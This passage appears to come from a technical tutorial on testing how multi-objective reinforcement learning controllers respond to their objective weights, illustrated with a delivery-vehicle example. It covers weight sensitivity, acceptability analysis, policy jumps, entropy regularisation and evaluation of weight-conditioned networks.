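Haddad and Sanders, in *Selection of discrete multiple criteria decision making methods*, applied the test to ratings of six US Coast Guard officers. Performance of duties had the largest weight, 0.296, but the critical weight was the 0.254 on interpersonal relations. By their calculation, cutting that weight by 6.299% reversed the order of the second and third officers. The two are almost tied, at 0.169 each, and the rounded scores in the paper imply a cut nearer 1%. When Haddad and Sanders switched to PROMETHEE II, a method that ranks options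 by comparing them in pairs, performance of duties became the critical criterion. Which weight is critical therefore depends on the scores and the method as well as the weights.

Neither of those two officers ranked first in the original calculation, so their reversal wouldn't matter to someone choosing only the top candidate. Similarly, reversals among lower-ranked policies don't matter to an operator deploying only the top one. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* distinguishes the smallest change that displaces the top option from the smallest that alters any part of the ranking. In its example of choosing a house, the weight on neighbourhood would have to fall by 8 percentage points from 18.8% to displace the top house. The uncertainty in that weight is under 1.5 points, so the choice is stable with respect to that weight alone. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision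 analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how far each weight can rise or fall before the ranking changes, without trial and error.

### Changing the weights together

Two weight changes that don't alter the chosen policy separately can alter it when they occur together. In the example with comfort, suppose the plausible intervals are 0.2 to 0.4 for speed, 0.12 to 0.28 for safety and 0.4 to 0.6 for comfort. Moving one weight at a time to either end of its interval takes six tests, and B wins all six. But A wins at weights of 0.4, 0.12 and 0.48, which are within their intervals and sum to 1. The vehicle would then have a safety score of 40, below its limit of 60.

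Saltelli and Annoni (2010) used a geometric argument to show how much of a range such tests leave out. Let k weights vary freely, each within its own interval, while one further weight takes up the difference. After rescaling the intervals to the same length, the range is a k-dimensional box. Every one-at-a-time test lies on a line through the centre parallel to one of the sides, so all the tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. The ball's share of the volume is

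π^(k/2) / (2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where π is the number 3.14159…, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This share is 79% for two free weights, 52% for three and only 0.25% for ten.

The 0.25% is the ball's share of the box, not a pass rate, since the tests don't examine the whole ball and policies don't necessarily fail outside it. Convexity gives a more direct result. If one policy is best at both ends of every line, it is also best throughout the region that those end points span. With k free weights, this region fills 1/k! of the box, which is half of it for two weights. With ten, twenty successful end-point tests prove that the same policy is best in only about one part in 3.6 million of the box.

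If the same policy is optimal at every corner of the box of weights, it is optimal throughout the box. With ten free weights, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners to test. Testing the corners is also enough to find the maximum regret of a fixed policy, because regret is a convex function of the weights.

Tests at the corners aren't enough to support the limits claim, so an analyst also has to check weights inside the range. Between w = 0.2 and w = 0.7, the controller selects A and C at the two corners and B only in the interior. If B broke a noise limit, tests at the corners would not reveal it.

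A grid can vary the weights together, but with many objectives it takes too many training runs. Joint random sampling needs fewer because the analyst chooses the number of draws, however many weights there are. *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models* (1997) uses this approach, changing the weights simultaneously and analysing the results statistically.

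The other approach is to search for the worst case. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) calculate the smallest change to the weights that puts a given option first. In the comfort example, A ties with B after moving 0.075 of weight from safety to speed, whereas a cut of 0.1 is needed when only the safety weight changes. *Decision Making Methods* also describes a technique by Mészáros and Rapcsák that varies the scores and weights together within intervals. This would suit a controller whose value vectors are noisy estimates.

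If the analyst has the complete list of policies, such a search can be exact, because for a weighted sum it reduces to linear programming. With learned policies, every step may require a new training run, and behaviour can change abruptly or not at all as the weights change, so earlier results give little indication of which weights to try next. The search is still a good way to find failures, and one confirmed failure disproves the limits claim. A search that finds none doesn't show how common failures are, because the weightings weren't chosen at random.

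### Acceptability analysis

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, associated with Risto Lahdelma and Pekka Salminen, uses random sampling to show how the top-ranked policy varies across the whole range of weights. The analyst puts a probability distribution on the weights, draws many weight vectors and records which policy ranks first for each. A policy's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it ranks first, and its central weight vector is the average of the weights in those draws.

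With two objectives, sampling is unnecessary because the index and central weights follow from the switching points. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, B's index is 0.571 − 0.25 = 0.321. Its central weight vector is 0.411 on safety, the midpoint of its interval, and 0.589 on speed.

| Policy | Index, w from 0 to 1 | Central weight on safety | Index, w from 0.3 to 0.7 | Index, w from 0 to 1, safety scores halved |
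|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.125 | 0% | 40% |
| B | 32% | 0.411 | 68% | 33% |
| C | 24% | 0.691 | 32% | 17% |
| D | 19% | 0.905 | 0% | 10% |
| E | 0% | none | 0% | 0% |

The central weight vector is useful when people can't state their weights. The analyst can tell a committee that B suits someone who thinks a point of safety is worth about 0.7 points of speed, and C suits someone who thinks it is worth 2.2. Committee members may find it easier to recognise their own view than to come up with a number.

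The index is the probability that a policy is right only if the distribution describes what people believe about the weights. B's index more than doubles when the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.7. An even spread of weights is not neutral either, since halving the safety scores raises A's index from 25% to 40%. The index also doesn't measure how far a policy falls behind when it doesn't come first. E's index is zero, although E comes within 1.2 points of the top score at w = 0.571.

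Even the method of drawing the weights can change the result. Drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each objective and dividing each number by the total produces too many weightings near the middle. With two objectives, this reduces A's index from 25% to 17%. Drawing the numbers from an exponential distribution instead gives every region of equal size the same chance. With ten objectives, though, even this correct method gives one objective more than half the weight in only about 2% of draws, so an analyst who considers such a lopsided weighting plausible has to sample it deliberately.

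### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the analyst draws 300 weight vectors independently, trains a policy for each, and finds that all 300 meet the acceptability limits. If a share p of the distribution leads to failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the distribution fails. When no failures occur, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of draws, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. At the four hours per policy that O'Driscoll and colleagues reported, training on one machine would take 50 days for 300 policies and 500 days for 3,000.

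This limit doesn't depend on the number of objectives, which is the main advantage of random sampling over a grid. But it applies only to the distribution the analyst sampled. The failing 1% may contain the weighting that a particular customer wants, and a customer who wants speed above all will choose from the part of the range where A wins. Suppose the range runs from 0.248 to 0.5 and A wins only in the lowest 0.8% of it. Then 300 uniform random draws would miss that part about 9% of the time, while a single test at the lower end would find it.

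If the engineers find a failure and repair the controller, they also have to draw new weightings for the next test. A clean result on the same 300 weightings would no longer support the 1% figure, because they adapted the controller to those weightings. When each weighting gets only one training run, the 1% refers to combinations of a weighting and a training seed, so a weighting could fail with half of all seeds and still pass the test by luck.

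### Ranges over learned objectives

Sometimes engineers can't measure the objectives directly, and a model has to learn them from people's judgements. A range of weights on the learned objectives may then correspond to a different range on the true ones.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study an expert who compares two recorded runs and can prefer either one, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across all objectives, and incomparability depends on how much those differences disagree. They prove that these answers can identify the sum but not the individual objectives.

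Part of the ambiguity is a matter of scale. An expert who sees large conflicts between objectives and tolerates them gives the same answers as one who sees small conflicts and reacts strongly to them. The designer has to assume some sensitivity to conflict, and overestimating it makes the learned objectives more alike than the true ones. Let c be the true sensitivity divided by the assumed one. With two objectives, a weight w on a learned objective then acts as a weight of

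½ + c(w − ½)

on the true objective, provided the two objectives have kept their labels, which the answers don't guarantee. The comparisons don't reveal c.

Suppose the vehicle's speed and safety scores are the true objectives and c is 0.4. Varying the learned safety weight from 0 to 1 varies the true weight only from 0.3 to 0.7, which is less than half of the range the test appears to cover. No weight in that range selects policy A, so the analyst would conclude that every possible weighting meets the safety limit. But a true safety weight of 0.2 would select A, which does not meet the limit.

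With three or more objectives, the direction can also be wrong. Drago and colleagues show that infinitely many rotations of the learned objectives around the equal weighting fit the expert's answers equally well, so only equal weights are certain to keep their meaning. Under one such rotation, with c = 1, learned weights of 0.5 on safety, 0.3 on speed and 0.2 on comfort act as true weights of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47, which puts safety last instead of first. Learned weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give safety a true weight of −0.13, so training would reward the vehicle for being less safe.

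If the true rewards are linear in known features, the comparisons cannot rule out errors this large, but these results don't show that a trained system will have them. Engineers can check for a serious rotation by raising one learned weight at a time and seeing whether the corresponding physical measurement, such as the number of near misses, improves.

Asking about each objective separately also removes the rotation. Chen and colleagues do this with the walking robot, using a language model to compare recorded runs on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness in turn. But the scale of the scores is still arbitrary. In the standard model they fit to the answers, a difference of 1 between the scores of two runs means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the language model prefers the higher-scoring run. More consistent answers about one objective therefore spread its scores further apart, even if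 the robot's physical performance varies no more than before. The weights of 1.5 on velocity and 1.0 on stability can't be interpreted as a trade-off between speed error and tilt until someone measures how much each learned score changes with speed error and with tilt. That measurement would have to be repeated during training, because Chen and colleagues keep updating the scoring model while the robot trains.

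## Jumps in behaviour that the weighted score hides

Policies A and B both score 77.5 at w = 0.25, where the best policy switches from A to B. The delivery vehicle's safety score jumps from 40 to 70 at this point, but the best weighted score barely changes, going from 78 at w = 0.24 to 77.5 at 0.25 and 77.4 at 0.26. An analyst who plots only the best weighted score sees an unbroken line with a slight bend at the jump.

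### Why the score stays smooth

Changing the safety weight by δ changes a policy's score by δ times the difference between its safety and speed scores. Among the five policies, D has the largest difference, 62 points. Changing the weight by 0.01 therefore changes each policy's score, and the best score, by at most 0.62 points.

A similar limit applies to any change in the reward, whether or not it comes from the weights. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, sets it out as the starting point for a theory of unstable policies. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε in any state and action, then their optimal values satisfy

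|Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The best discounted total is Lipschitz continuous in the reward, meaning that it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the reward. If the reward changes by at most ε at each step, the discounted changes are at most ε, γε, γ²ε and so on, which add up to ε/(1 − γ). The multiple is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, changing the weight w by 0.01 changes the combined reward by at most 0.01 per step and the best total by at most 1.

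The separate objectives have no such limit, because their weighted changes cancel out at a switching point. Going from A to B at w = 0.25 raises safety by 30 points, which adds 7.5 to the weighted score, and lowers speed by 10 points, which subtracts 7.5. An objective with a small weight can therefore change a lot without affecting the weighted score. If safety had a weight of only 0.01 at a switching point, a loss of about 0.3 points of speed would offset a gain of 30 points of safety.

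The jump changes the slope of the best score, which equals the selected policy's safety score minus its speed score. At w = 0.25 the slope goes from −50 to −10. An analyst who has only a record of weighted scores could look for bends like this one, but noise can easily hide them. Plotting each objective separately against the weight is simpler and shows the size of the jump directly.

### How ties produce the jump

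A controller chooses the action with the highest value, so a tiny change in one of two nearly equal values can reverse its choice. Suppose braking has a value of 5.00 and accelerating 4.99. Adding 0.02 to the value of accelerating raises the best value by only 0.01, but the vehicle now accelerates instead of braking.

Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action, both under that reward and under all rewards close to it. For a controller with a finite list of actions, this means the policy stays exactly the same for small enough changes. If the best action leads every alternative by at least g in every state, the bound above implies that a reward change of ε can shrink that lead by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), so the policy stays the same for any change below g(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 1 point, this limit is 0.005 per step.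 When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, the best action can also shift gradually, so not every change in policy is a jump.

Now suppose two actions, a₁ and a₂, tie for best in some state and the controller takes a₁. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make it switch, by working backwards from the values:

1. Raise the value of a₂ by ε, leaving every other tied action as it was.
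2. Calculate the reward function that would produce these new values, by subtracting from each value the discounted best value of the states that follow.
3. Compare the new reward function with the original. They differ by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is as small as one likes.
4. However small ε is, a₂ is now the only best action, so the controller has to take it.

Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If m actions tie, each has probability 1/m before the change, and a₂ has probability 1 after it. The share of probability that moves is (m − 1)/m, which is at least half.

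Xu's proof allows any small change to the reward, whereas changing the weights alters the reward in only a few directions. A weight change can break the tie between A and B because their value vectors differ, but policies with the same value vector stay tied at every weighting. For example, two versions of B might take different streets but have the same speed and safety scores. The route then depends on something else, perhaps the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

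However, a small change in the weights can only cause a jump to a policy that already scored close to the best. Xu shows that after a slight change in the reward, actions can suddenly drop out of the set of best actions, but a clearly worse action can't suddenly join it. At w = 0.25, A and B are both best policies, and moving the weight in either direction removes one of them from the set. Analysts can therefore prepare for jumps by listing every policy that scores close to the best at their chosen weights and examining how each one behaves.

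### Xu's experiments

To test the theory, Xu trained three models based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that processes text and images. The training prompts came in three classes (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored the answers in each class. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same prompts in the same proportions. The only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model, but their results differed widely on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and the results again changed greatly.

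Xu considers this strong evidence that small changes in a reward can shift the whole policy. It is indirect evidence about weights, because neither comparison changed a weight. Xu's theory includes weights that depend on the prompt, but Xu takes them as given and keeps them fixed.

Xu also doesn't report how far the modified reward model's scores moved. The theorem concerns the largest difference over all states and actions, and a modification that seems slight to its designer may change some scores a lot. Xu raises a similar objection to another group's experiments, in which leaving out one training dataset shifted a model's performance. Xu calls those results only suggestive because nobody knows whether the change to the effective reward was small, and the same caution applies to the result with the 200 missing prompts.

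A more serious problem is that Xu reports no repeated runs or error bars. Retraining Model-1 with a different seed might have changed its results as much as modifying the reward model did. This is plausible under Xu's own theory, in which random variation during training constantly perturbs the policy and can lead two identical set-ups to different results where many actions tie.

Two other studies show how much results can vary when only the seed changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained each of several language models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Training made every model substantially more harmful, so the seed affected the size of that effect but not its direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training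 recipe and found a spread roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Neither figure applies directly to Xu's much larger model, but without a similar figure for that model, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the modified reward.

The training method may also have amplified small differences, even without any ties. Xu's settings include group normalisation, which compares the eight answers to each prompt and usually divides their rewards by the spread within the group. Answers with almost equal rewards can therefore produce a strong training signal. In an appendix, Xu says the theory lacks systematic empirical validation, which seems right.

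One case that Xu borrows does involve a weight. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a language model to give correct answers of a requested length. An answer earns 1 for being correct and loses 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which it misses the target length. Xu interprets the penalty as a tie-breaker among the many equally correct answers. But an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for being correct, so the model could simply be responding to a sizeable penalty.

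When the plausible range for an objective's weight starts at zero, analysts should test a small positive weight as well as zero. At zero, policies that differ only on that objective get the same weighted score, and any positive weight breaks the tie.

### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation prevents abrupt switches by rewarding the policy for choosing at random. The designer adds α times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward at each step. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number α, called the temperature, determines how much randomness is worth. The best policy then takes action a in state s with probability

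exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α),

where the sum covers all available actions b, and Q now includes the entropy bonuses from later steps. Actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, so a tie no longer causes a jump. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes a single random choice between A and B before each trip. B scores 40w − 10 points more than A, so the probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + exp(−(40w − 10)/α)).

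| Weight on safety | Chance of B, α = 0.1 | Chance of B, α = 1 | Chance of B, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 99.8% | 65% |

At a temperature of 1, the chance of B rises smoothly from 12% to 88% between w = 0.20 and w = 0.30. Each trip still follows either A or B, so raising w increases the proportion of trips that follow B without making individual trips gradually safer.

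Randomising also makes the controller use the unsafe policy at weights where it otherwise would not. At w = 0.30 an ordinary controller always selects B, but the regularised one still selects A on 12% of trips. Its average safety score is 66.4, so it would pass a check that the average is at least 60, even though A fails this requirement. The operator would have to raise w to about 0.365 to keep A below 1% of trips. This is hard to detect from the weighted score either, because at temperature 1 the randomness lowers it by at most 0.28 points at any weight.

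A smooth change can also be too steep to be useful in practice. Near w = 0.25, raising the weight by 0.01 moves about 10% of trips from A to B at a temperature of 1, and 48% at a temperature of 0.1. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Xu's bound would allow a complete change of behaviour when the reward changes by only 0.0002 per step. Xu's training runs used a related safeguard, a penalty for departing from the starting model, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

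Raising the temperature makes the change more gradual but the choices worse. At a temperature of 10 and w = 0.40, the vehicle uses A on 35% of trips, although A scores 6 points less than B. Xu calls this a "blurring" of behaviour, and notes that a language model may keep producing subtly wrong answers if the reward barely penalises them. Engineers sometimes train with the entropy bonus and then deploy a controller that always takes the most probable action, which removes the randomness and brings back the jump.

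### Similar returns, different behaviour

The jump from A to B is easy to find because it shows up in the speed and safety scores. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which policies have nearly the same returns on every objective but act very differently.

Mone and colleagues' main example is a variant of the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark in which treasures lie both to the left and to the right of the submarine's starting point. The two policies with the most similar returns head in opposite directions, and the neighbouring policies with the least similar returns behave the most alike. The researchers imagine that the left side is hostile or restricted territory and that the designers overlooked this, in which case the returns would not show which policies enter it.

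They propose a diagnostic procedure with three steps:

1. Train a set of policies with different trade-offs, and record 50 runs of each.
2. Train an encoder, a neural network that compresses the states and actions of each run into three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. Average these over a policy's runs to summarise its behaviour.
3. Measure how far apart the policies are in returns and in behaviour. Then watch recordings of those that are close in returns but far apart in behaviour.

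Two scores summarise the comparison in step 3. Continuity, which here has nothing to do with the continuity of values, is low when a policy's nearest neighbours in returns behave very differently from it. Trustworthiness is low when its nearest neighbours in behaviour have very different returns. For N policies and k nearest neighbours, continuity is

1 − 2/(Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k).

The sum includes every case in which one policy is among another's k nearest neighbours in returns but not in behaviour, and r is the first policy's rank by similarity of behaviour to the second. A score of 1 means that no such case exists. Mone and colleagues use k = 2.

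| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Treasure along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that control their joints continuously. HalfCheetah trades speed against effort, and the one-legged Hopper trades forward progress, jump height and effort. Both get high scores, which suggests that returns are usually a good guide to behaviour. But a few exceptions among 160 policies barely affect an overall score, and the procedure found some in Hopper. One policy jumps aggressively and often loses its balance, while another with similar returns makes smaller, more cautious movements. An operator comparing their returns would have had little reason to expect this difference. In HalfCheetah, the difference between the two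 policies the researchers picked out was hard to see in the recordings.

The encoder also introduces error. In the smooth version of the treasure task, neighbouring policies should all be equally far apart in behaviour, but the distances the encoder produced ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. In the two-sided version they ranged from 0.5 to 1.75, so the encoder still separated the clear cases.

A more important limitation is that Mone and colleagues trained the robot policies only once, although they trained the encoder with five seeds. The difference between the two hopping styles might therefore come from the different weights or from chance during training. Retraining the policies at the same weights with other seeds would help to tell which.

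In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in simulated highway driving. They grouped 12 policies twice, once by returns and once by five important states from each policy, meaning states where the choice of action most affects later rewards. Agreement between the two groupings was mostly at about chance level. Three fast policies had similar returns, but two overtook readily while the other kept a long distance from the car ahead. Twelve policies is a small sample, and five states leave out most of a drive, but recordings confirmed that the driving styles differed.

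Neither method shows whether a difference matters. The researchers can find a policy that keeps a longer distance or hops more violently, but someone who knows the road or the robot has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

### Checking acceptability directly

Each objective should have its own limit, which the engineers check separately for every policy that the weights might select. A heavier weight is a poor substitute because, as *Position* (2025) points out, a penalty weight sets a trade-off and doesn't specify the level the designer wants. The paper, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of a designer who wants a neural network to use 50% of its parameters. Starting from one penalty that gives 25% and another that gives 85%, the designer has to halve the interval between them five times to reach the target. A training method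 that takes the limit as an input can find the solution in one run.

For the delivery vehicle, maximising speed subject to a safety score of at least 60 selects B. Raising the limit to 75 selects E, which no weighted sum can select. A small change in the limit can still cause a jump, since raising it from 70 to 71 replaces B with E and lowers speed from 80 to 68. But if the measurements are right, the selected policy always meets the limit, so the jump can't take safety below it.

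A limit on an average can allow rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a safety score of 70 on every trip, and another has a score of 70.7 on 99 trips out of 100 and zero on the remaining one. Both average about 70, so their value vectors don't show the difference. An operator who cares about it needs a separate limit, such as one on the crash rate or on the average score over the worst 1% of trips.

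Checking such a limit takes many trials. By the same rule as for sampled weightings, showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trips without a crash. Testing 11 policies from a sweep of the weights would take 330,000 trips. That is realistic only in a simulator, so the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

The engineers should also record behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as braking, distance to pedestrians and choice of route. The most useful comparisons are between policies on either side of a switching point, and between policies with nearly equal returns. Numerical limits work for behaviour that someone has anticipated. For the rest, people have to watch some of the recordings, and a diagnostic like that of Mone and colleagues can help them choose which.

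The analysis has to cover several training seeds at each weighting, because learning algorithms often miss the exact optimum. Suppose training can return any policy within 2 points of the best score. B leads A by 40w − 10 points, so training could return either policy anywhere from w = 0.2 to w = 0.3. The switching point at 0.25 becomes a band, and an operator who relies on the safety limit should keep w above 0.3 rather than 0.25. As with measurement errors, the band is wider for policies with similar value vectors.

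Averaging over the seeds would hide the problem. If half the runs at w = 0.25 produce A and half produce B, their mean safety score is 55, which describes neither policy. The analyst should report every run and apply the limits to the worst one. To attribute a difference in behaviour to the weights, the analyst also must show that the difference is larger than those between seeds at the same weighting.

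Testing only a handful of seeds can miss a failure. If 20% of runs at some weighting breach a limit, five runs will all pass about 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The cyber-defence study took four hours per policy. At that rate, 14 runs at each of 11 weightings would take one machine about 26 days. A team without that much time would do better to concentrate the extra runs near switching points and wherever a policy that breaches a limit scores close to the best. If the operator will deploy one trained network and never retrain it, the other seeds matter much less, and it is more useful to test that network.

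## Testing a single network that takes the weights as input

Engineers can train one network for all weightings instead of a separate policy for each. This weight-conditioned policy receives the weight vector as an input along with its usual observations, so an operator can change the weights after training and immediately see how the behaviour changes. If the behaviour doesn't change, the controller may be robust to its weights, or the network may not have learned to use them.

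### Training one network for every weighting

At Disney Research, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, trained such networks to make a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot imitate recorded movements. They used seven objectives, including the accuracy of the joint positions and the smoothness of the motion. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector w for each episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
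2. Run the policy with w as an input, recording a separate reward for each objective at every step.
3. Calculate an advantage for each objective, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that predicts future returns and has one output per objective.
4. Combine the advantages using the same weights, w₁A₁ + … + w₇A₇, and make actions with a positive total more likely.

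The critic predicts unweighted returns but still needs the weights as an input. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that future returns depend on the policy's actions, which depend on the weights.

Training took about five days per character. Alegre and colleagues could then evaluate 8,192 weightings by running the same network with different inputs. Training a separate policy for each weighting would take one machine more than 22 years, even at one day per policy.

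### How a network comes to ignore its weights

Suppose the delivery vehicle's network has learned to follow policy B whatever safety weight w it receives. A sweep from w = 0 to w = 1 then gives a speed of 80 and a safety score of 70 at every weight, with no switching points, no jumps and no breach of the safety limit. The true regret is 10 points at w = 0 and 22 at w = 1. But if the analyst takes the best achievable scores from the same sweep, the calculated regret is zero, and the same-policy, low-regret and limits claims all appear to hold.

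The vehicle may be safe to deploy, since B meets the limit. But it would be wrong to conclude that the weights don't matter, because if an operator raises the safety weight after a near miss, the vehicle will drive exactly as it did before.

Ambadkar and colleagues describe networks that ignore changing weights and settle on a safe average behaviour. In their experiments, the training signals from different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. They added a penalty that is smallest when the difference in behaviour between two nearby weightings is proportional to the distance between them. Without it, training on a simulated humanoid produced only a single trade-off. For sensitivity analysis, the drawback is that the penalty would discourage a network from correctly behaving the same way everywhere between w = 0.3 and w = 0.5, where B is the best policy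 throughout.

Relabeling old experience can also narrow the range of weights a network works for. Some developers replace the weights they requested in a stored episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. If a one-legged robot shuffles forward briefly and falls over, training treats that shuffle as the requested behavior. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabeling in 36 combinations of algorithm and task and found that it made results worse in 19 and better in one.

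They measured the damage as the share of weightings at which the policy scores less than 90% of what it would have scored without relabelling. Blending 25% of the achieved trade-off with 75% of the requested weights cut this share from 69% to 6%. They also found that the standard relabelling formula turns negative returns into zeros, so it never gives weight to objectives that consist only of penalties, as many safety objectives do.

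### Why standard scores miss the problem

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, tested whether standard scores can identify a network that responds to its weights. The researchers used Tetris, a Snake game with many competing snakes, and a simplified team battle game, each with three objectives. They compared an agent that received the weights as input with two that could not respond to them. One was an ordinary agent trained on a single total reward, and the other was trained with random weights but never received them as input. For each method and game, they trained agents with 30 random seeds, selected the best runs, and evaluated them at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

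Hypervolume, the most common score, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes an agent's results match or beat. In two of the three games, the ordinary agent had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility. The study calculates expected utility by taking the best of all the agent's results for each weighting, even if the agent produced that result under different weights. A delivery network that produced speed when asked for safety, and safety when asked for speed, would therefore get a perfect expected utility. Sparsity, which measures the gaps between results, did separate the weight-conditioned agent from the others, but it doesn't measure whether the results match the requested weights.

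The researchers propose Spearman's rank correlation instead. For each objective, it compares the order of the weights with the order of the returns. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always goes with a higher return, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary agent | Hypervolume, weight-conditioned agent | Rank correlations, weight-conditioned agent |
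|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.428 | Clearing several lines 0.874, fast drops 0.733, rotations 0.695 |
| Team battle | 1.330 | 0.365 | Experience 0.737, avoiding death 0.520, destroying towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 1.021 | Avoiding death 0.959, food −0.160, eating other snakes' remains −0.655 |

The weight on towers had almost no effect, and remains tended to be eaten less when the weight on eating them was higher. An overall score for either agent would have hidden this. But the researchers selected the best runs, so the correlations don't show how much the response to the weights varies between seeds.

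A negative correlation is a stronger warning than a merely low one, because raising one weight while keeping the ratios among the others fixed can never lower the best policy's return on that objective. To see why, let V be the value vector of the best policy at w. Move a share t of the total weight to objective k, which gives w′ = (1 − t)w + teₖ, where eₖ puts all the weight on objective k. If V′ is the value vector of the best policy at w′, then

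w · (V′ − V) ≤ 0 and w′ · (V′ − V) ≥ 0.

The second expression equals (1 − t) w · (V′ − V) + t(V′ₖ − Vₖ). The first term can't be positive, so V′ₖ must be at least Vₖ.

The study's 30 weight vectors also varied the ratios among the other weights, so even a perfect controller could have a correlation below 1. But with evenly spread weights, its correlation shouldn't be clearly negative. The study suggests that Snake's reward design may be the cause. Another possible reason is that the proof assumes a fixed environment, whereas the other snakes are learning too.

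*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk with five adjustable style objectives, such as arm swing and smoothness. Here too, hypervolume is a weak check on whether a policy responds to the weights. Huang, Chen and colleagues calculate that a policy scoring 0.5 on all five objectives regardless of the weights would have a hypervolume of about 0.03, and conclude that their methods, at 0.10 to 0.32, must be responding to the weights. But a policy that ignored the weights and scored 0.7 on all five would have a hypervolume of 0.17, higher than three of their four methods.

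Their separate sweeps for each objective provide better evidence. In one of their two simulators, they combined the advantages as Alegre and colleagues did, and a higher weight produced a higher return in 81% of comparisons on average. For smoothness, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### A two-part test

A weight-conditioned policy should respond correctly to large changes in the weights and perform acceptably across their plausible range. The table shows how both requirements apply to the delivery vehicle.

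| Network | Plausible range of w | Policy at w = 0.1 and 0.9 | Responds correctly | Meets the safety limit in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows B | 0.3 to 0.7 | B, B | No | Yes |
| Reverses the weights | 0.3 to 0.7 | D, A | No | Yes |
| Works correctly | 0.3 to 0.7 | A, D | Yes | Yes |
| Works correctly | 0.2 to 0.5 | A, D | Yes | No |

For the response test, the analyst raises each weight in turn from near 0 to near 1, keeps the ratios among the others fixed, and checks that the matching return rises. This sweep has to extend well beyond the plausible range. Between 0.3 and 0.7, a network that always follows B scores at least 90% of the best achievable, so even the measure used by Bonin and colleagues would not reveal a problem. Between 0 and 1, the network falls below 90% at about 23% of weightings. The response test should be run in a simulator because some of the extreme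 weightings will produce unsafe behaviour.

The analyst should inspect the whole curve. Huang and colleagues measure responsiveness by averaging the slopes between neighbouring points, but when the weights are evenly spaced, the intermediate values cancel out and only the two endpoints affect the result. For a correctly working vehicle, the result would be the rise in safety from 40 to 92 divided by the width of the sweep, which would not reveal the 30-point jump at w = 0.25. They also count changes in the other objectives as unwanted leakage, but some of these changes are the correct response to the weights, since the vehicle has to slow down to become safer.

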